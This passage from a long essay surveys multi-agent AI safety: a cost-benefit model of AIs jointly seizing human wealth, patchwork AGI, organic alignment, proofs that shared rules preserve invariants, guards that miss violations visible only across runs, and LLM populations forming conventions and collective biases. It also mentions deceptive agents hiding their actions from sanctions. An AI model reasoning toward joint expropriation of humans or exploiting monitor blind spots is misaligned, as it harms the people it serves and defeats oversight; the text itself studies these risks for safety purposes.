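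A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. This multiplies each AI's wealth by 1/(1 − *s*). Suppose the seizure also adds a probability *p* that a given AI will later lose everything in the same way. Its expected wealth is then (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*) times what it was before, so joining in pays only if *p* is less than *s*. If humans own half of all wealth, the added risk must exceed 50% to deter the AIs, but if humans own 1%, a risk just over 1% is enough. Assadi's argument therefore becomes stronger as humans' share of wealth shrinks, which is encouraging because they would then be least able to defend themselves.

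All of this depends on *p* being a real risk, and the example of the farmer and the hen implies that *p* is close to zero. Assadi says his argument would fail if one AI outgrew all the others, if AIs coordinated so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace, or if they treated the line between humans and AIs as the natural place to stop. He concludes from the history of conquest that the danger is greatest when a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly, as European settlers did the Tasmanians in the nineteenth century, and smaller if many kinds of AI join mixed organisations gradually. He put the chance of an explosion in AI abilities driven by software alone at 5–10%, partly because AI research would then have to continue with a fixed supply of computing power.

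### A general intelligence made of parts

Both arguments so far assume that powerful AI systems will exist and are about how those systems will treat one another and us. A third argument is about where their abilities will first appear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that this range of abilities may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

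For instance, an agent assigned a financial report might pass parts of the work to others. One searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. Together they produce a report that none could have written alone. Cost encourages this arrangement, because the best model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist will often do. Standard protocols for communication between agents make specialists easier to find and combine. A new program for assigning tasks might even make the whole network suddenly much more capable.

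Developers test and align the systems they build. If general ability arises among agents that different developers built separately, no developer has tested the group that has it, and it may arrive without anyone noticing. So someone must design safety for the network as well. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They propose four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation.

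They say that several layers give strong protection if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four when the layers fail independently, but one in ten does when they always fail together. Independence is hard to guarantee when many agents are copies of one model. If the monitors also ran on that model, one blind spot could weaken two layers at once.

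One objection is that a single system may become general first. Part of the case for a patchwork was that agents could not complete long tasks. Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models had a time horizon of under three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours. Paliskara and colleagues also found that a single coordinator often did better than a team, so dividing up work does not reliably add ability.

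This weakens the prediction more than the recommendation. Companies will still use cheap specialists for routine work, even if one expensive model could do everything. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that fully general systems may need the same kind of governance if they are allowed to work together. The case for protecting the network therefore still holds if a single system reaches general intelligence first, though it loses the special urgency that came from the risk of general intelligence emerging unnoticed.

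### Cells in a body

A different tradition draws on biology. Emmett Shear founded the company Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin to study what they call organic alignment. According to Softmax's *Align to flourish*, liver cells and muscle cells do different things day to day but share a deeper goal, the flourishing of the body. Families, teams and nations come together in a similar way. The company wants to understand this process mathematically and use it to align people and AI systems with one another.

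Most AI laboratories try to make a system obey a person or a set of rules, which Softmax calls hierarchical alignment. The argument against this is that it works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which will happen more often as the system gets cleverer. Control therefore works best on weak systems, which need it least. An agent that has taken on the good of the group as its own goal should instead get better at serving the group as it gets cleverer. On this argument, developers should raise agents in groups where they learn to depend on one another. Softmax plans to begin with small groups in simple simulated worlds, then combine them into larger ones, and eventually include humans.

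Shear accepts that organic alignment has its own dangers. He says it fails like cancer, while hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. In a coup, someone seizes the top of a chain of command and the rest of the chain carries out the new orders. Cancer starts when one cell stops serving the body and multiplies. Cells must keep working to stay aligned, and they can make a mistake at any step. Shear says that an AI trying to take over everything has already become cancerous.

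The analogy's main weakness is that agents working for rival companies lack the common interest that a body's cells share. Nearly all those cells carry the same genes, so a liver cell loses nothing, in evolutionary terms, by serving the whole. The fact that this method evolved is also weak evidence that it is better than top-down planning, because evolution could not have produced a top-down plan. A group of AIs could also flourish as a body that doesn't include humans.

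Shear responds to the danger of cancer by saying that bodies need both cells that generally try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they don't. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend on whether the immune system can keep up with the attackers. It also makes organic alignment much more like a system of norms and sanctions than the talk of shared goals suggests. Hanson's side also objects that an agent's devotion to the common good is an inner value, which outsiders find hard to check, and harder still as the agent gets cleverer.

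### Learning what a community accepts

Like Gillian Hadfield, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues doubt that there is one set of values for developers to put into an agent. They think people mostly act on a sense of what someone in their position does in a given situation. People learn this from what those around them approve of and punish, and it varies between communities and changes over time. A remark that is normal among surgeons in an operating theatre may be cruel at a patient's bedside.

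Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell have compared the instructions people give an AI to a contract. No contract can list everything the parties expect of each other, so custom and the courts fill the gaps. A removal worker who is paid by the box knows not to smash a vase in the way, even though the contract does not mention vases. An AI's instructions have similar gaps. If good conduct depends on local norms that no list can capture, an agent must be able to learn those norms and must have a working community to learn them from.

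This makes the population the source of good conduct as well as the place where conduct has effects. It also raises an old objection to moral relativism, that communities can have terrible norms. An agent that learned what was appropriate in a slave-owning society would help catch runaways. A newcomer that fitted in at the consultancy advising the bank would likewise have learned to ignore ethical objections.

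A defender can answer that fixed lists of values also come from particular people or groups. Shen and colleagues, for example, used one company's principles to grade how ethical proposals were. Leibo and colleagues want many overlapping authorities that can check one another, which would give an agent more to go by than its immediate neighbours. This answer is fair but incomplete, because it leaves open which authority an agent should follow when they disagree. In practice, given the conformity that De Marzo and colleagues found, an agent that readily learns its community's norms may just as readily learn bad ones from a few persistent neighbours.

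### What the agents must already be like

Critics make a more basic objection to all of these arguments, which is that a rule for the whole population only works on agents willing and able to follow it. On this view, individual alignment has to come first. Agents that faithfully served their users could help them design good rules, negotiate with one another and warn of approaching disasters. Agents that lied to their users would use the same rules to hide what they were doing, and a government that relied on them for advice might not find out until it was too late.

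The complaint is strongest when it concerns ability, because writing a rule for everyone does not give anyone the means to follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues made coders responsible for the whole system, and the rule failed even though the coders were cooperative.

The complaint about willingness is only partly right. Many people who would like to steal don't, because they expect to be caught. Sanctions can also deter an agent with bad values, if others can detect what it did and it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property so that they have something to lose. Sanctions don't protect against an agent that can hide its actions or is strong enough to ignore the penalty.

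Waiting for individual alignment to be finished is also a problem, because developers are releasing imperfectly aligned agents that already affect one another. Critch and Krueger's advice to prepare early makes sense even for someone who expects better-aligned agents to provide most of the safety later.

Only some of the five arguments offer an alternative to individual alignment. Critch's does not, since he calls the two kinds of intervention "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary". Tomašev and colleagues also want protection for the network alongside protection for each agent, which is one of their four layers. Shear rejects obedience as the goal of alignment, but he asks more of each agent than his opponents do, since it must care about the whole group. Leibo and Hadfield would replace a fixed set of values with an ability to learn norms, but developers would still have to train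 that ability into each agent and test it.

Only Hanson's argument claims that people could live safely with agents whose values are bad. The agents would still have to understand the law, care about what they could lose, and be too weak to overturn the law, alone or together.

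## When do rules that every agent obeys make the whole system safe?

A shared law can protect people only if the agents obey it. Even if they all do, the system may still be unsafe, because the law can fail to preserve the system invariant it is meant to preserve. Researchers who work on robots, databases and self-driving cars have studied when obedience is enough, and in many cases they can prove whether it is.

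### Proof by induction

Suppose several agents share a budget of 100, and the invariant is that their total spending never exceeds 100. Each agent follows the rule that it may buy something only if the price plus the total already spent is at most 100. The invariant holds at the start, when nobody has spent anything. If it holds before a purchase, it also holds afterwards, because the rule keeps the new total within 100. By induction, it holds after every purchase.

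This is a proof by induction, and an invariant that every permitted action preserves is called an inductive invariant. The proof does not depend on what the agents want, how clever they are or how many there are. This makes it attractive for a population with many owners, since nobody has to inspect the agents' values.

The guarantee holds only if the agents act one at a time and each sees the true total when it checks. The proof must also cover everything that can change the total, including events no agent chose, such as a late fee.

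If agents act at the same moment, the second step has to cover every combination of actions that the rules permit, because actions that are harmless alone may do damage together. An agent that sees only part of the system cannot tell some states apart, so the rules can safely permit an action only if it would preserve the invariant in every state that fits what the agent sees. Designers can meet these requirements by writing stricter rules or by making agents wait for one another.

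### Traffic laws for robots

The social laws of the 1990s are early examples of rules that designers proved safe in advance. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) describe a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with different members of the department programming each one. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. A rule such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

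A law that banned all movement would also prevent collisions, so safety cannot be the only test. Shoham and Tennenholtz define "focal" states as the situations an agent may need to start from or reach. They call a law useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan guaranteed to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with.

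Their main example is an *n*-by-*n* grid. Robots move from square to square and collide if two are on the same one. If the robots cannot sense one another, one law that works requires them all to keep moving along a single loop that passes through every square. They advance together, so they never collide, and each eventually reaches its target. But on a 100-by-100 grid the loop has 10,000 squares, and a robot whose target is just behind it must go almost all the way round.

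If the robots can sense the squares next to them, a much looser law is also safe. It divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way streets, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. Inside each block, robots follow a set route with set waiting times. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3*n* steps under this law. The robots still choose where to go and in what order.

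A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but no known method finds a useful law efficiently in every case. An action may achieve its purpose only if the law bans another action, which an agent may need for a different purpose. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that choosing a consistent set of bans is NP-complete in general. Designers need to find the law only once, before the agents start work, which makes the difficulty less serious. An efficient method does exist for agents whose state splits into separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, if only a few laws affect each part.

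A law may also need memory. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) study agents that act simultaneously and see only part of the system. In one of their examples, a producer makes one item at a time and two customers keep asking for it. If a law forbids serving either customer whenever both are waiting, that customer never gets anything. If there is no law, the producer may serve the same customer forever. A law that makes the customers take turns ensures that both are served, but it requires a record of whose turn it is. Finding a law with memory is even harder, and no method can do it in every case in polynomial time.

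All these results assume that every agent obeys the laws, but if different people design the agents, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow (Tennenholtz 1998).

### The smallest law that works

A law can be safe and still forbid more than it needs to. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, look for laws that prevent every prohibited outcome with as few bans as possible. Suppose three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. One safe law gives each factory its own day and bans it from the other two, for a total of six bans. But three bans are enough if the first factory is banned from day 1, the second from day 2 and the third from day 3. Each factory can then choose between two days.

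Any safe law needs at least three bans. There are three prohibited outcomes, one for each day, and each consists of three actions. To prevent an outcome, a law must ban at least one of its actions, and no action belongs to more than one of these outcomes.

In larger systems, prohibited outcomes often share actions, so one well-chosen ban can prevent many of them. Shi and Naumov show that finding the law with the fewest bans is then equivalent to vertex cover, a well-known graph problem that is NP-hard. A fast method can find a law with at most *k* times as many bans as the smallest one, where *k* is the number of agents. Guaranteeing anything noticeably better is also NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard some problems are to approximate, is true. The guarantee is still helpful for three factories, but for a thousand agents the law might contain a thousand times as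 many bans as necessary.

Shi and Naumov also consider a weaker goal, that whenever the fish die, either someone has broken the law or someone had a lawful way to save them. Suppose the law only bans the first factory from dumping on day 1. The fish can now die even if everyone obeys, for example if all three factories choose day 2. But either the second or the third factory could have prevented this by choosing day 1, when it knew that the first would stay away. Such a law leaves no gap in responsibility and gives the factories more room to make their own arrangements. But it does not preserve the invariant, so it suits harms that people can compensate for afterwards better than disasters.

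Applying identical bans to everyone can also make a law useless. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and the choices must not match. If the law bans heads for both, both choose tails and the choices match. The only safe law that treats the agents alike bans both options. A law that assigns heads to one and tails to the other solves the problem, much as a traffic light stops traffic on one road while letting it through on the other. A shared rule for a population of identical agents may therefore have to refer to each agent's role or number. This fits the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, in which giving agents different numbers helped two models spread their requests across the servers.

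### Keeping a safe distance

Self-driving cars provide a worked example in which each agent follows a rule using only what it can see. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a proof of safety because testing alone would take too long. To show by driving that a car causes less than one death in a billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software.

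The simplest RSS rule is for a car following another along a single lane. The rear car must keep a gap large enough to stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time *r* to respond, and until then it may accelerate at up to *a*. After that it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The smallest safe gap is

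*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². Before it responds, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

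If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and then it must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not start again until the gap is safe.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and no collision can happen until the gap becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap is still just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

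The inductive invariant has to be stronger than "the cars are not touching", because a car travelling at 20 m/s one metre behind another may have no way to avoid a collision if the front car brakes. The proof needs the condition that the rear car either has a safe gap or has responded properly ever since it lost one. Designers of rules for other agents must likewise find a condition that rules out the harm and guarantees that a safe next action always exists.

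The rule works for many cars because each car can deal with the others one at a time. For each nearby car, it calculates the greatest acceleration it may use, and then it obeys the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would fail if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

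The guarantee is only as good as its assumptions. The table shows how the safe gap changes when one number in the example changes.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m |
| Response time is 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Rear car may brake at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has assumed at most 8, a gap of 56.5 m may be 5 m too short. A car could avoid this by assuming that every car ahead might stop instantly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the numbers so that all drivers can rely on the same assumptions. The single-lane rule also assumes that cars never reverse, and all the rules require each car to measure distances and speeds correctly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*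 (2022) cites later versions that allow for uncertain perception and for swerving.

If every road user satisfies the assumptions and responds properly, there are no accidents. The guarantee is weaker for a single car that follows the rules among reckless ones. It will not cause a crash, but it may be unable to avoid one when other cars surround it.

Critics have questioned how precise the rules are. RSS assigns blame by looking back to the moment when the situation became dangerous. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) argues that cars that receive delayed information may disagree about when that moment was, and that it is not obvious that every accident has one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS does not express its rules in formal logic, so nobody can work out all their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection by translating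 the model into a form that the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check, and proving that the rules prevent collisions along the direction of travel.

### Two purchases of 60

The budget rule at the start of this section fails when two agents act at once, for the same reason that Sterling's two agents could overspend their $100,000. If each wants to buy something for 60, both see a total of 0 and buy, spending 120 together.

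Databases often face this problem too, because copies of the same data on distant servers handle requests independently and combine their results later. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) shows that this is safe exactly when the permitted actions have a property called invariant confluence. Actions have this property if, whenever two copies start from the same valid state and each takes only steps that keep its own state valid, combining the results gives a valid state.

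Bailis and colleagues prove that this property of a system's actions is necessary and sufficient for the system to be able to meet four conditions at once: every copy always satisfies the invariant, no request has to wait for another, every request goes ahead unless it would break the invariant in its own copy, and all copies eventually agree.

The budget fails the test. Starting from 0, each copy can validly reach 60, but together they make 120, which is over the limit. No cleverer check by each agent could avoid this, because an agent that has heard nothing from the other cannot tell whether the other has spent 60 or nothing. The purchase should go ahead if the other has spent nothing, so the agent will also buy when the other has spent 60.

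The answer depends on the invariant and the action together, as these examples from Bailis and colleagues show.

| Invariant | Action | Safe without consultation? |
|---|---|---|
| Total stays below a limit | Add to it | No |
| Total stays below a limit | Subtract from it | Yes |
| Balance stays above a minimum | Add to it | Yes |
| Balance stays above a minimum | Subtract from it | No |
| No two records share a number | Choose a particular number | No |
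| No two records share a number | Take any free number from one's own range | Yes |

The last row suggests repairing the budget by giving each agent its own allowance of 50, like the $50,000 limit in the earlier example. Each agent's check then depends only on its own spending, which no other agent can change, so it no longer matters whether they act at the same time.

As before, the allowances also forbid some safe purchases. If two agents can spend any amounts, the safe combinations form a triangle on a graph with one agent's spending on each axis. The allowances permit only a square inside it, which has half the area. For *n* agents, the allowances permit *n*!/*n*ⁿ of the combinations that the shared budget would allow, which is less than 0.04% for ten agents with allowances of 10 each. An agent could ask another for part of its unused allowance, but then the two would have to communicate.

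Communication takes time. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon could agree on about 12 conflicting requests a second, and that servers in eight regions around the world could agree on slightly more than two. This would be very slow for agents that buy and sell at machine speed.

Many rules do not need coordination. Bailis and colleagues examined a standard database benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier. Of its 12 invariants, 10 needed no coordination, and the other two needed it only to number orders in strict sequence. By coordinating only the numbering, they processed more than 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the best earlier result. Agents might similarly be able to act freely most of the time and coordinate only on a few shared limits. The designers would first have to state all the invariants correctly, because this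 method protects only the ones they state.

### What a check on single actions cannot catch

Many developers protect people from LLM agents with a guard, a program that approves or blocks each action before the agent takes it. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that an agent can break a policy even when the guard has correctly approved every action. They study one agent at a time, so the failure doesn't require a second agent acting at the same moment.

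Some of these failures are easy to repair. In one experiment, an agent managing a calendar had consent to share only a limited total amount of information. An agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose made little difference, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked everything the agent had shared prevented all violations and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs. The limit becomes an ordinary system invariant once the guard records the running total. By contrast, an agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even with no guard.

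Other policies cannot become invariants of this kind, even if the guard records the entire run. Suppose an assistant that arranges meetings is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. The user is free at both times in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own. But if the assistant chose the time based on why the slot was busy, its offer reveals private information.

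Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this policy. An assistant that always offered 10 o'clock would comply with the policy, and its run could look exactly like the first one. A guard that blocked the first run would therefore also block a compliant assistant, and the same is true of the second run. The violation lies only in the difference between the two runs, so a more intelligent guard that still saw one run at a time would not help.

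Nine language models then served as guards in 30 tests each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the assistant. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in 3 of the 30 tests, but it also blocked a harmless version once. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 tests. All nine models always blocked an obvious violation, so they were not simply too lenient.

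Pandey and colleagues surveyed six existing guard designs, and none of them compares different runs. They judged the designs from published descriptions, without running the software, but the proof applies to any guard that checks one run at a time. Developers can accept some false alarms, or they can compare runs, either during use or in a later audit. Comparison gives less certainty when a model's answers vary at random, because a difference between two offers may then be due to chance, and only many runs can show a pattern.

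A better option in this example is to restrict the assistant's information by giving the part that proposes times only a list of free slots. Its offers then cannot depend on why the other slots are busy. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful, since those reasons might have helped it choose a convenient time.

The evidence that real agents break this policy is weak. Pandey and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 80 chances to break it and found no violation. But the model complied on its own, and no guard of the usual kind could have confirmed that it did. Checking would be even harder in a population of agents, because the runs to be compared may belong to agents with different owners.

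### Estimates that do not add up

The same kind of problem affects what agents believe. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four LLM agents estimate which sector will produce the year's largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up. One agent estimates the probability for infrastructure companies, another for companies that build models, a third for companies that make applications, and the fourth for everything else. The launch must fall into exactly one of these categories, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they added up to 2.50.

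Each estimate was a valid probability on its own, and no agent knew how the others' questions related to its own. A system that used the four estimates as prices for bets would still lose $1.50, because it would pay $2.50 in total for four bets that each return $1 if they win, and exactly one of them would win.

Kotawala proves that when each agent supplies its own part of the answer, coherent parts are guaranteed to make a coherent whole if and only if the whole only has to satisfy the separate constraints on each part. The allowances of 50 meet this condition, since any two permitted amounts are safe together. The shared budget of 100 does not, and neither do four probabilities that must add up to 1.

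To see how often this matters, Kotawala combined answers from four mid-range models to 1,876 sets of related questions. The combined answers were incoherent in 33% of cases where one question was whether two events would both happen, and in 94% of cases where the questions divided up all the possibilities. With more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answers to the second type of question set were incoherent in 97.8% of 268 cases. These percentages count even tiny errors, and the average error was 39% smaller with these models.

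Telling the agents about the constraint also helped only partly. On 20 difficult sets of questions, Kotawala showed each agent the other possible outcomes, the other agents' estimates and the requirement that the estimates sum to 1. The average error fell by about 43%, but none of the sets became fully coherent. A capable planning agent that could question the specialists repeatedly achieved coherence in all 200 of its trials, but it made nearly seven calls to a specialist for each outcome.

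A simple calculation can do the same with one call for each outcome. It replaces the estimates with the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the constraint. In the example, the total is 1.50 too high, so it subtracts 0.375 from each of the four estimates. On questions whose answers later became known, this made forecasts slightly more accurate for three of the four question types and showed no clear benefit for the fourth. The calculation requires a component that receives all the estimates and already has the relations between the questions. Kotawala supplied these relations explicitly and left open how a system could recover them from agents' ordinary conversations.

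## How do agents come to share a convention, and can they settle on a bad one?

In every design so far, someone wrote the rules before the agents started work. But many shared rules have no author, such as the way people in a town greet each other. If AI agents can also reach agreement by themselves, they could share rules without a designer, but nobody would have checked what they agreed on.

### Conventions without a designer

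The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in *Convention* (1969). On this account, people follow a convention because they expect others to, so the group could have settled on a different one and kept to it for the same reason. The economist H. Peyton Young later modelled how a group arrives at a convention. In his model, people look at a sample of what others did recently, choose the best response to it, and occasionally make mistakes. Early accidents become precedents that others follow. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, recount one of Young's examples, a survey of how landowners and labourers shared the harvest in over 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but villages with similar soil and rainfall used different ones.

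This process does not guarantee a good result. Suppose agents can exchange messages in an old format or a new one. Two agents gain 3 each if both use the new format, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. When everyone uses the old format, an agent that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. If a share *x* of the population uses the new format, the new format earns 3*x* on average and the old one earns 1 − *x*, so an agent gains by switching only when *x* is more than a quarter. Below that tipping point, each agent does better with the old format, even though agents who all use it earn only a third of what they would if they all used the new one.

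Some bad patterns are not conventions, because no alternative would last. Anagnou and Salge give the example of trading firms that spend heavily to react a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. No market settles on a slower pace, since the first firm to speed up would take the profits. By contrast, when Emilio Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market in 2020, different runs settled on different prices, mostly well above the competitive level. A population with a bad convention may keep a better one once something has moved it there, but a race will start again unless someone changes the rules of the market, for example by processing trades in batches.

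### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether LLM agents can form a convention from nothing. They used the naming game, which researchers had already played with human volunteers. It works like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points won or lost.
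3. Both agents choose a letter at the same time. If the letters match, each gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
4. Each agent adds the result to its record and drops the oldest entry once the record is full. The program then picks another pair.

The instructions tell agents to maximise their own points. They do not mention a wider population, so no agent is trying to bring about general agreement.

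At first, few pairs match. Several letters are about equally popular for a while, then one becomes more common until all the agents use it. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed by about round 15. A round is a batch of interactions whose size is proportional to the population. Llama 2, the weakest model, took longer. With Llama 3, populations of 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds, and agents that could choose from all 26 letters also agreed.

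Agents tend to keep a choice that worked and drop one that failed, which explains much of this. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its first partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Once a letter becomes slightly more common, its users match more often and keep it, while users of other letters fail more often and switch. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a similar game chose as if they were predicting what a partner would do from what recent partners had done.

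The game rewards agents for coordinating. Anagnou and Salge object that such experiments supply the agents' stakes and so cannot reveal which stakes LLMs bring with them. The results therefore show that agents can find a convention when they are rewarded for matching, but not that they would look for one unprompted. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that even with these rewards, some agents treated their partners as opponents and accepted a loss to inflict one on them.

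### A preference that no single agent has

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though every letter earned the same reward. The order of the list cannot explain this, because each agent saw it freshly shuffled every time. In some cases, the model itself had a bias toward certain letters. When the list included the whole alphabet, individual Llama 3 agents had a strong bias toward A, and their populations agreed on A.

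But populations also favoured one letter when the individual agents did not. A Llama 3.1 agent choosing between Q and M with no record of earlier play picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. It still showed no clear preference in its second interaction, but by its third it chose M 56.3% of the time, and all 40 populations settled on M.

The preference lay in how the agents responded to experience, so a test of an agent with an empty record would miss it. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, and failing both times, an agent next chose M 84.8% of the time. In the mirror-image case, after playing Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would be the same if the agent treated the letters alike. Repeated interaction lets this difference build up.

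The other models gave less uniform results. Llama 3 populations always chose M, Llama 2 populations chose one letter in 36 of 40 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations split 26 to 14. Forty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time, so Claude's result is weak evidence of bias. The bias does not seem to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When the version of Llama 3.1 without that training was tested on a pair of random strings, the rate at which it chose one of them rose from 50.6% to 63% by the second interaction.

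Letters are harmless, but a population could favour one group of people over another in the same way. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words from a test for stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". Running an LLM for every choice would have been too expensive in large populations. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, so the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each record and used the results to simulate populations.

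With 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference of individual agents, sometimes created a preference where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents favoured "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his", although individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

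Population size also mattered. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and only the systematic tendency remains. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement therefore ended on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests 20 agents may therefore see two possible outcomes where a population of 100,000 has only one. In two cases, large Llama populations never reached agreement.

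This makes it harder to distinguish a convention from a built-in preference. Anagnou and Salge count a pattern as a norm only if similar populations can end up with different ones. By that definition, a word that large populations always settle on is not a norm. This is partly useful to a designer, because simulation can predict an outcome that never varies. But the method requires listing every possible record, which is impossible for agents that remember long conversations.

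### Were the agents repeating a known experiment?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that nobody can distinguish these results from a model repeating experiments it has read about. Many papers on naming games are in print, so an LLM might recognise the game and reproduce the usual result. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), that the objection does not account for the uneven choice of names or the tipping points. In the original experiments, they had also rewritten the instructions in two other styles and replaced the letters with random six-character strings. Populations still agreed and still favoured one string. Even a model that remembered that players usually reach agreement could not have remembered which of two random strings they agreed on.

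Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with 12 small models that run on one consumer graphics card. Populations of 24 agents formed conventions with ten of the models. With five models, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, although two random choices from ten names would match only one time in ten. These agents seemed not to be negotiating at all.

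However, every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, the five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree instead of 50, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. Each model's agents still all chose the same name, so they shared a preference for the name itself, but they also had to negotiate somewhat. Of the eight models in this test, seven agreed every time and the eighth agreed in two of three runs.

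Other changes that should not have mattered strongly affected whether agents formed a convention. Phi-3 agents agreed in 90% of runs when each agent's description was written as a sentence, but never when it was presented as a table. Llama 3.1 8B agents went from never forming a convention to always forming one when they were described as self-interested.

For safety, whether agents' habit of agreeing carries over to unfamiliar situations matters more than where the habit comes from. Agreement that results from shared training is still agreement, but if a change of layout can prevent it, a designer cannot count on the agents to find a convention whenever they need one.

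### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

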